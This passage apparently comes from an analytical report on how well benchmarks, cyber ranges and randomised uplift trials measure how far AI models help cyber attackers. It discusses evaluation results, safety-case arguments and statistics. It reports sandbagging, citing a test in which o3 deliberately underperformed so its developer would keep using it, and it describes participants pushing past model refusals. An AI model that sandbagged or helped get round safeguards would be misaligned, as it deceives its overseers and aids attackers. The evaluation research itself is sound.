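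This approach makes the fifth premise more plausible, because the tasks correspond to stages that probably hold attackers back. However, the 12,000 attempts show what people tried to do with AI, in cases Google could observe, rather than where attackers get stuck. If AI was useless at some difficult stage, attackers may have stopped asking for help with it, and the stage would look unimportant in the data.

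The researchers therefore needed expert judgement to identify the bottlenecks. Google DeepMind's later risk modelling for Gemini 3 Pro used more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years, with one or two specialists estimating the cost of every stage of each attack. The tasks still end with capturing a flag, and the main published results are the shares of tasks solved. Converting those shares into money or time saved by an attacker again requires judgement.

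### Why scores may understate uplift

Most of the objections so far are that a model may score high but provide little uplift. A low or moderate score can also understate the uplift a model provides.

One reason is that evaluators often give models a small computing budget. Google DeepMind's tests allowed Gemini 2.0 Flash only 30 commands per attempt. Milner and colleagues stopped each attempt once it had cost $3, and their six models recovered a median of 36% of the flags on Cybench. One of the six was Claude Opus 4.8, yet Anthropic had already reported a score of 93% for the older Opus 4.6. The six also included weaker models, and the two teams used different software, so the budget explains only part of the difference. But a criminal group hoping for a $100,000 ransom can afford far more than $3 per attempt. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that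 models process, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit.

Weak supporting software can also limit what a model can do. A language model needs a program to pass its commands to the right tools and return the results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that in many tests of AI agents, errors in using tools account for more than half of the failures. Gemini 2.0 Flash often failed by choosing the wrong option for a command or inventing one. An attacker with better software could get more from the same model. Attackers as a group can try many set-ups and share the best, whereas evaluators usually try one or a few.

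Better tools do not always make a score more accurate. Milner and colleagues cite an experiment in which web search raised an AI agent's score from about 13% to 24%. Search made the test more realistic in one way, because attackers can also search the web. But the agent got several of the flags from published solutions, which do not exist for a real victim's network.

Most benchmarks also leave out the person working with the model. Suppose an attack requires 20 commands, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If any error ends the attempt, the model will succeed about 36% of the time. If a person notices and corrects half of the errors, the chance rises to about 60%. Noticing an error message doesn't take expertise, although correcting the problem may take more skill. Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to get stuck trying small variations on one idea, and a human partner could have told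 it to try something else. Trials with people directly test how much this teamwork adds.

Finally, many real attacks are simpler than competition puzzles. Sanabria points out that criminals want easy money and still find plenty of victims using flaws that have been public for years. In September 2026, Sanabria had seen no sign that zero-day attacks were increasing. A model that fails a difficult cryptography puzzle might still help criminals write scripts, search stolen files for valuable documents or copy a company's website. Cybench tests little of this work directly. Where attacks are already easy, uplift would appear mainly as more attacks.

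These reasons matter most for low scores. A larger budget cannot raise Mythos Preview's 100% on Cybench, but it could greatly raise the score of a small model that anyone can download, which may be the kind criminals use.

### Why failure and success are different kinds of evidence

A model that solves a task without a shortcut has the ability to do that task. A failure is less conclusive about capability, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluators may have given it too little time or poor tools.

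When the question is uplift, failing a benchmark task is stronger evidence than solving it, provided that the test is thorough and the task is easier than the attack. A model that cannot exploit a simple flaw on an undefended machine is unlikely to exploit a similar flaw in a defended network. If it succeeds on the undefended machine, it may still fail in the network, or the attacker it helps may have been able to do the same thing alone.

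Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model would significantly help a certain type of attacker. Suppose also that 95% of helpful models pass the evaluator's test, and so do 40% of unhelpful ones. If the new model fails, the chance that it is helpful falls from 50% to about 8%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 70%.

Poor testing would make the failure much less reassuring. If 40% of helpful models failed because of small budgets or bad software, a failure would lower the estimated chance that the model is helpful only from 50% to 40%. Saturation makes a pass uninformative. Once 95% of unhelpful models pass as well, the evaluator's estimate stays at 50% after a pass.

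### The cyber inability safety case

In 2024, leading models still failed most of Cybench, and researchers proposed using such failures in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes one version, the inability argument, in which the risk is acceptable because the AI system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

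Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, applied this idea to cyber attacks. Their argument has several steps:

- **Find the easiest routes to serious harm.** If a model cannot help with the attacks that require the least skill, it probably cannot help with harder ones. The main example is a technical non-expert who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure.
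- **Choose proxy tasks.** The template uses one set of capture-the-flag tasks for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. It suggests Cybench as a possible source for the first.
- **Set a limit for each set.** The model must not raise the non-expert's performance to that of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up. To set the limit, evaluators need to know how well both groups do without AI.
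- **Test the model thoroughly.** If it stays below the limit, the developer can argue that it would not give the non-expert significant uplift.

For example, suppose non-experts with a search engine solve 10% of the tasks and apprentices solve 30%. If non-experts with the model solve 15%, they have improved but are still well below the apprentices. The developer would count this as evidence of low risk.

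Goemans and colleagues added a separate part for new kinds of attack, which nobody can list in advance. For these, the developer would have to monitor how people use the model after release and be ready to withdraw it. Both are hard once people have downloaded the model.

If the tasks are poor proxies for real attacks, a model's failure on them does not show that it is low risk. A model might fail every task and still help with a simpler attack, or with a skill that the tasks leave out. Developers also have a commercial incentive to choose tasks that their model fails. Even with good tasks, testers may not bring out everything the model can do. For example, a government might train the model on private vulnerability data, which the developer could not reproduce.

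A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of this. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* has since cited tests in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on science questions so that its developer would keep it in use.

The template also has a gap that its creators acknowledge: it focuses on whether AI raises an attacker's skill and does not fully account for more frequent or larger attacks. A criminal who used a model only to make more attempts would therefore never exceed the limit.

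Small doubts about each claim can add up because the argument depends on many claims. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small part of this template with seven components. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 90% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 48%. Both figures assume that the components are independent and that the argument needs all of them. A developer with several separate arguments for the same claim could tolerate more doubt about each argument.

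Once a model passes the proxy tasks, the developer can no longer use them to support the inability argument. The model may still pose little risk, because any of the five premises could be false. Developers commonly respond by finding a harder test. Google's Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the 12 hard tasks in Google DeepMind's collection, but Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 and exceeded the company's warning level for cyber risk. Google DeepMind then relied partly on the model's failure at the 13 simulated whole attacks to conclude that it remained below the more serious level.

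A model's failure on a harder test supports a narrower claim. The original argument worked because the tasks were meant to be easier than the simplest harmful attack, so a model that failed them would also fail at the attack. A model that fails at a complex attack designed to challenge professionals may still help with a simple one. Its failure can support Google DeepMind's claim about high-impact attacks, but not a general claim that the model gives criminals no uplift.

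By 2026, OpenAI was also making a narrower claim, that GPT-5.6 Sol fell below its "Critical" level of cyber capability. It rated the model "High", one level down. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model below that level could still give less ambitious attackers a great deal of uplift. To argue that such a model is safe to release, a developer has to show that its safeguards would prevent misuse or that the model would reliably refuse to take part, and a Cybench score is not evidence of either.

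## Do cyber ranges and tests on real software come closer to real attacks?

A cyber range, or simulated network, gives a model a goal that may be dozens of steps away. The model has to plan, move between machines, keep track of what it has learned and recover when an approach fails. Standalone puzzles, such as those in Cybench, test these skills much less.

AISI reported results for three ranges in 2026. The best models released by February could not finish any range they were given. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra finished the hardest of the three in every run.

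### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. AISI planted a route to the goal and included no defenders. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, although its original paper on the range, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14 hours.

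Counting steps lets evaluators compare models before any of them can finish. The original paper covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and an attacker could raise it without any extra skill. The best run completed 22 steps, which the researchers estimated to be about six of the 14 hours of expert work, so the last ten steps made up more than half of the total.

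Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery. The newest models in the paper completed fewer than 1.5 steps on average.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish either range. Reports of its success rate differ because AISI tested two versions. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that it finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, with an average of 22 steps. It got stuck in the ordinary office network of Cooling Tower, so its failure to finish that range is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

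AISI then received a newer version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) calls this newer version the "April" version because Anthropic gave it to selected partners on 7 April, but AISI's April report covers an earlier internal version.

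| Range | Model | Results published | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | By June 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | By June 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | None |
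| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | By June 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Success counts from only ten attempts are noisy. A model with a constant 45% chance of finishing each attempt would succeed three times or fewer in about 27% of ten-attempt tests, and six times or more in about 26%. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself, though the first successes on Cooling Tower strengthen it. The same caution applies to GPT-5.5, for which gentic.news reported an earlier count of two in ten.

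Ranges can also separate models that perform similarly on isolated tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models that anyone can download with the leading closed ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a downloadable model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on isolated tasks, but on the range The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a step or because it could not sustain a long plan. This matters for uplift because a human partner with little technical skill might be able to help with the plan but not with the hacking.

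### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and nobody deliberately built an attack route into it. The model had to gain administrator control of the company's research systems.

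GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt about the true success rate, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a one-in-20 chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

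Both Astra models score 100%, so only time and cost distinguish them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The widely quoted figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. All these costs are far below the $100,000 average ransom that Murray, Quarks and colleagues assumed for attacks on small companies.

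The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. The models' actions largely answer the objection that a test task always contains a weakness planted for the model to find.

AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards for these runs, so they show what the models can do without them. How much less a member of the public could get the models to do depends on how well the safeguards hold. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Zero Energy result applies most directly to attackers who have defeated the safeguards, or who can download an equally capable model in the future.

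Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give a watchful security team time to notice and cut off the intruder, but the test cannot show whether such a team would have noticed.

The models also had a head start because a configuration mistake let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outer ones. They had no login details, but AISI says they in effect began as an attacker who already has a foothold. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of whether models can gain that foothold themselves. If attackers can gain a foothold in only one company in 20, a model that always succeeds from there will still fail against the other 19. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will test the two starting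 points separately.

Zorz lists further simplifications. AISI turned off one group of Windows protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Both probably made the attack easier. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. This could have made the attack easier or harder, because a larger network is harder to navigate but has more places where an attacker might get in.

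Other conditions held the models back, as they had no internet access and no person to steer them. AISI expects that better supporting software or a larger budget could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". The evidence is therefore strong that these models can take over a fairly well-built network from the inside when nobody responds, but much weaker for a monitored network that the attacker has not yet entered.

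### How fast solvable tasks are getting longer

AISI also tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. Using a collection of isolated hacking problems, it estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. If *d* is the doubling time in months, then:

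Length after *t* months = starting length × 2^(*t* ÷ *d*)

In a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes with a doubling time of eight months, or about 94 minutes with a doubling time of 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting change of pace.

The estimate has several weak points. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the token limit, so the collection is too easy to measure the task length at which such a model starts to fail. The trend also depends on few models, although leaving out any one released before Mythos Preview still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

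Other researchers have found similar rates. The Decoder describes a study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's data on general software tasks. The studies used different tasks and success thresholds, so their rough agreement is good evidence that the abilities grew quickly. None of them measured how the abilities carry over to defended networks, and a doubling in task length need not double an attacker's chance of success.

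### Short tasks and long scenarios

The security company Irregular tests models for OpenAI with three sets of tasks. The Atomic Challenges are short problems with a single objective. CyScenarioBench consists of long scenarios in which the model has to carry an attack from start to finish. FrontierCyber uses current software and devices that anyone can buy or download. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on all three:

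| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Challenges: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The short tasks show only a modest difference between the models, and part of it may be noise. In Irregular's earlier report, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the same Sol model scored four to six points higher in each of the three categories. It also solved all 22 medium and hard tasks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra solved 20. That count alone could make the newer model look slightly worse.

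On the long scenarios, the success rate more than doubled. Small improvements at each step can cause a jump like this. If a scenario has ten steps and a single failure ends it, a model that succeeds at each step 88% of the time will finish about 28% of its runs, and one that succeeds 95% of the time will finish about 60%. On single steps, the two models would look nearly the same. Irregular's scenarios do not follow this pattern, since a model can recover from mistakes, but the example shows why short tasks can miss a change that matters to an attacker.

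CyScenarioBench scores can also be compared between companies, which Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular. Epoch AI lists 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. Comparisons with GPT-6 Astra are less certain because Irregular has changed the set of scenarios. Sol's first result covered 11 scenarios, and Astra's covered 10.

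Models have not clearly improved at avoiding detection in Irregular's tests. GPT-5.5 averaged 54% on these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56% in Irregular's earlier report and 51% in the later one, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%. Scores for every other skill stayed near the top or rose over the same period. The detection scores are important because AISI's ranges do not test undetected movement. However, they come from a small set of short tasks, so they do not establish that models have reached a limit.

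### Finding flaws in current software

In FrontierCyber, the model gets a goal on a real system but no information about how to achieve it, and nobody has planted a flaw. Some challenges require the model to discover a new vulnerability, while others can involve a known one. A model that solves a challenge has compromised a product that people use.

GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite". Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty are only a rough guide, as First Solve Times are for Cybench. The comparison between the two models is more reliable because both attempted the same set. Sol's earlier result of 19 out of 197 came from a different set, so its higher result of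 34 out of 226 does not show that it improved.

In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-day vulnerabilities, including flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile phone. Irregular had switched off one of the browser's protective layers, so a real attacker would need a further flaw to get past that layer. Irregular concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

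How quickly a model can exploit a flaw matters as well as whether it can find one. In one of Irregular's tests, Sol exploited a flaw five hours after developers had added a fix to the program's public code. The corrected version reached users four days later. Such a short delay was much safer when a specialist needed several days to write an exploit.

ExploitBench and ExploitGym test exploitation without discovery. Both give the model a description of a real flaw and measure how much control it can gain. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. ExploitGym contains 898 flaws in V8 and other software, including the core of the Linux operating system.

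According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account of OpenAI's results, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model may have done better on the older flaws because it learned about them in training. The recent ones may also be harder, or fewer of them may allow an attacker full control. The two scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart. The 39.0% score is more relevant to attacks on newly announced flaws, but the 100% score still matters because some criminals look for victims who have not installed old updates.

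noze gives GPT-6 Astra's score on ExploitGym as 42.4%, which looks low partly because of how the benchmark is built. Its creators told Epoch AI that only about 60% to 70% of the flaws can give an attacker the required level of control in the default setting. If OpenAI used that setting and the full set, the model succeeded on roughly 42.4 ÷ 0.65, or 65%, of the flaws where success was possible.

### The tools around the model

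The consulting firm Booz Allen combines several tests in its Cyber Weapon Index, which follows an attack through seven stages from gathering information to controlling the network. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that rating the model alone understates the risk, which also depends on the tools and software around it. The Next Web's headline, *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, illustrates the point. If inexpensive software can remove the differences between models, a ranking of models is a poor guide to which of them criminals could use.

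Refusals varied too. One model refused a task because it had no login details, while a version tuned for security work did it. A test in one set-up is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond in another.

Booz Allen's results also depended heavily on whether the testers had planted the flaw. Nearly every model succeeded when they had, but all nine scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of software. This result and Irregular's finding that models can discover zero-day vulnerabilities can both be true, because a single difficult target can defeat a model that succeeds on many others. Irregular's 226 challenges give a better estimate of how often models succeed, and even GPT-6 Astra failed at more than half of them.

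In October 2026, Booz Allen extended its tests from office networks to physical equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated industrial laboratory. In one scenario, they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Earlier in the year, the best models had made almost no progress on Cooling Tower. The tests are too different to measure the improvement, but the new results make it risky to assume that industrial systems are protected because models are unfamiliar with them.

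### Counting newly found vulnerabilities

Another possible indicator is the number of vulnerabilities that people find with AI in software already in use. Companies publicly record the serious ones. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, so it examined these records for 21 organisations. In April, when Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview, reports of high and critical vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level. In May, they were 262% above it.

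The timing suggests that the model caused the rise, but spending changed at the same time. Anthropic's partner programme, Project Glasswing, offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. A rise of 262% means about 3.6 times as many discoveries. Companies would have seen the same rise with their old tools if they had spent 3.6 times as much on searching and each dollar had been as productive as before.

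There is evidence that earlier models could find many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE says even some small downloadable models recognised several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw is easier once someone has narrowed the search, so this may exaggerate what the small models could do alone.

Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly used several AI tools before receiving these results, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that the new model was more advanced than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so there may be few flaws left for even a much better model to find.

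Other partners were more impressed. Mozilla compared the model to elite human researchers, and the security company Palo Alto Networks said leading models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Both had received free access, so they were not neutral judges. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws. It is less sure about the improvement in finding flaws, where the main gains may have been fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Those gains save human time, which a raw count of discoveries does not measure.

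A more useful indicator would be the number of confirmed flaws found per dollar when different models search the same code. Even that would measure ability rather than harm, because once a defender finds and fixes a flaw, attackers can no longer use it on updated systems. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of the Linux kernel fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

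### Gaps that remain

Each of these tests removes some of the differences between a puzzle and an attack, but no test removes all of them:

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | FrontierCyber | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain of steps | Yes | Yes | Usually one target | No |
| No planted route or flaw | No | Yes | Yes | Real flaw, but the model gets a description |
| Current, real products | No, a simulation | Partly: real systems with older updates | Yes | Real software, older flaws |
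| Defenders who respond | No | No | No | No |
| Comparison with people who lack AI | No | No | No | No |

The lack of defenders matters most for long attacks. If each of 32 steps has a 2% chance of alerting someone who then ends the attack, about 48% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded will fail.

Many small companies have nobody monitoring their networks at night, or at all. A range without defenders is reasonably realistic for these companies, and the main doubt is whether the attacker can get in.

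The tests also leave out the human attacker. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours, which gives some idea of the labour a model could save, but not of what a novice would achieve with the model or how much faster a skilled criminal would work. AISI's tests on Zero Energy did not measure how much the models could help a person carry out an attack.

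## What happens when people attempt attacks with and without AI?

In an uplift trial, researchers give two groups the same hacking tasks, let only one group use AI, and compare the results. If they assign people to the groups at random, skill and motivation should be about equal in both, so a difference too large to be chance is probably due to the AI. A randomised trial is the most direct measure of uplift because benchmarks and cyber ranges do not compare people working with and without AI.

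A trial gives direct evidence only about the people and tasks in it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of running these studies in fields including biology, cybersecurity and education. Researchers who study misuse cannot recruit real criminals, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and constraints are different. They can also test only a few routes to the harmful goal, and one interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others.

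People in the control group can also secretly use AI, which makes the measured uplift too small. Suppose AI raises the share of people who complete a task from 20% to 40%. If a quarter of the control group uses it, 25% of that group will complete the task, and the researchers will measure an uplift of 15 percentage points instead of 20.

### Meta's study of 2024

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) asked 62 volunteers at Meta to take control of two practice machines. Half the volunteers were experts in attacking systems, and the rest had technical backgrounds but were not security experts. Everyone spent an hour on one machine with search engines but no AI, then an hour on the other with an unmoderated version of Meta's Llama 3 405B.

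Each attack had four phases, from scanning the network to gaining full control. The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, a rise of 22%, but none of them gained full control of either machine. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Neither change was statistically significant. The p-value for the novices was 0.34, so if the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

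The researchers randomised which machine each person attacked first, but the hour with AI always came second. People may have learned something in the first hour, which would make the model look more helpful than it was. Some may also have rushed the second hour to get to other meetings, which would make it look less helpful. A trial with separate, randomly assigned groups avoids both problems.

The study also gives a reason to measure results instead of asking people whether AI helped them. Of the 31 novices, 22 said they learned faster or more efficiently with the model. But people's opinions of the model were very weakly related to how much time they saved.

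### The RAND trial

RAND ran a larger trial, commissioned by AISI, between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which divided 157 participants into two equal groups, one with AI and one without. The participants were novices and more technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. The trial did not include expert attackers.

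The participants attempted three attack chains, with tasks that involved network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The AI models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, so they had to carry out the advice themselves.

| Measure | Novices | Technical participants |
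|---|---|---|
| Rise in completion of the easiest chain with AI | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who finished a challenge, with AI compared with without | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

The estimates of uplift for complete chains were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. Aguirre and colleagues report limited evidence that novices gained more.

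The 18 points measure uplift as a difference, whereas Murray, Quarks and colleagues use a ratio. A rise from 2% to 20% and a rise from 60% to 78% are both 18 points, but the first is a tenfold uplift and the second a 1.3-fold uplift.

The speed ratios compare only people who finished, which weakens the benefit of random assignment. AI may have allowed some slow novices to finish who would otherwise have given up. Their times would raise the AI group's average, while similar people in the control group would be left out. In that case, the true speedup would be larger than 2.2.

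AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift because AI seemed to give people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than improving their performance equally at every step. If this also happens outside the laboratory, the early effect may mainly be that more people attempt attacks. A trial that counts only completed attacks would miss most of this volume uplift. The researchers therefore advise AI companies to avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and defenders to prepare for more persistent ones.

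Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured what people could get from public products with their safeguards on. Murray, Quarks and colleagues assume that attackers can use a model's full abilities, so the trial would probably find less uplift than their method predicts even if both were accurate.

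### Why an insignificant result does not mean zero uplift

A result is statistically insignificant when chance could easily explain it, and in a small trial, chance can explain quite large differences. Suppose eight of 40 novices complete a chain without AI, and 15 of another 40 complete it with AI. The difference is 17.5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −2 to +37 points. AI might therefore have had no effect, or it might have nearly tripled the completion rate.

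A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. If AI raised completion from 20% to 37.5%, a trial with 40 people in each group would produce a significant result only about 40% of the time. This group size is hypothetical, but the RAND trial had only about 78 people in each group before the researchers divided them by skill.

Completion rates can also hide progress on the harder chains. If almost nobody finishes with or without AI, the rates will be close to zero in both groups, even if AI takes people from the first step to the second-last. The RAND researchers also counted intermediate steps, which reveals some of this progress.

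A biology trial of similar size had the same difficulty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes 153 novices who attempted laboratory work related to making viruses. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. But when the researchers combined data from the separate tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat reduced the novices' chance of success or more than doubled it.

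The RAND trial is therefore good evidence that 2025 chatbots did not enable most unskilled people to complete difficult attacks, but much weaker evidence about whether the chatbots gave small or moderate help.

### How quickly the trial went out of date

The trial ended in January 2026, and RAND published it on 28 May. By then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the oldest model in the trial, was 15 months old, and Claude Mythos Preview had completed a whole simulated attack on a company network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about ninefold in 15 months.

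RAND responded by giving the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the trial had eight hours, and almost none completed the harder challenges. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a program stopped responding.

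The re-test had no participants and no control group. It shows what the agent could do for the researchers, who infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could get the same result. The inference is plausible because the instructions were so simple, but nobody tested it on novices. The time and cost figures may also be slightly too low for a fresh target, because in at least one case a model built on the progress an earlier model had made on the same system.

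Safeguards might still stop some people from using a public product this way, but a company cannot block requests to a model that runs on the user's own computer. The downloadable model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 short cyber tasks, according to AISI, and came out only four months later.

A similar change has occurred in biology. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations from the biology trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so at least part of the original result reflected the quality of the models available in mid-2025.

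A model may even change during a trial. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone working on a cybersecurity study who had noticed the same public model begin to refuse more requests. If some participants use the model before such a change and others after it, the researchers will average the effects of two different products.

The comparison group also changes over time as AI becomes part of ordinary software. Suppose 10% of people complete a task without AI, and four successive models raise this to 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. If each trial compares a model with the previous one, researchers will measure an uplift of five percentage points each time, although the total has reached 20. They can avoid this by keeping a fixed reference group without AI, but that group will resemble real attackers less and less.

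### The trial beside Cybench scores

TakeoverBench, a website that tracks AI abilities, lists scores from Cybench's official leaderboard for two of the five models in the RAND trial and for a version of the model in Meta's study. Anthropic has published scores on 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks for the models in RAND's re-test.

| Study | Model | Cybench score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 8% | No significant uplift |
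| RAND trial, 2025–26 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | Mostly insignificant uplift for complete chains, with all five models together |
| RAND trial, 2025–26 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 38% | As above |
| RAND re-test, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | Agents solved every challenge; no participants |
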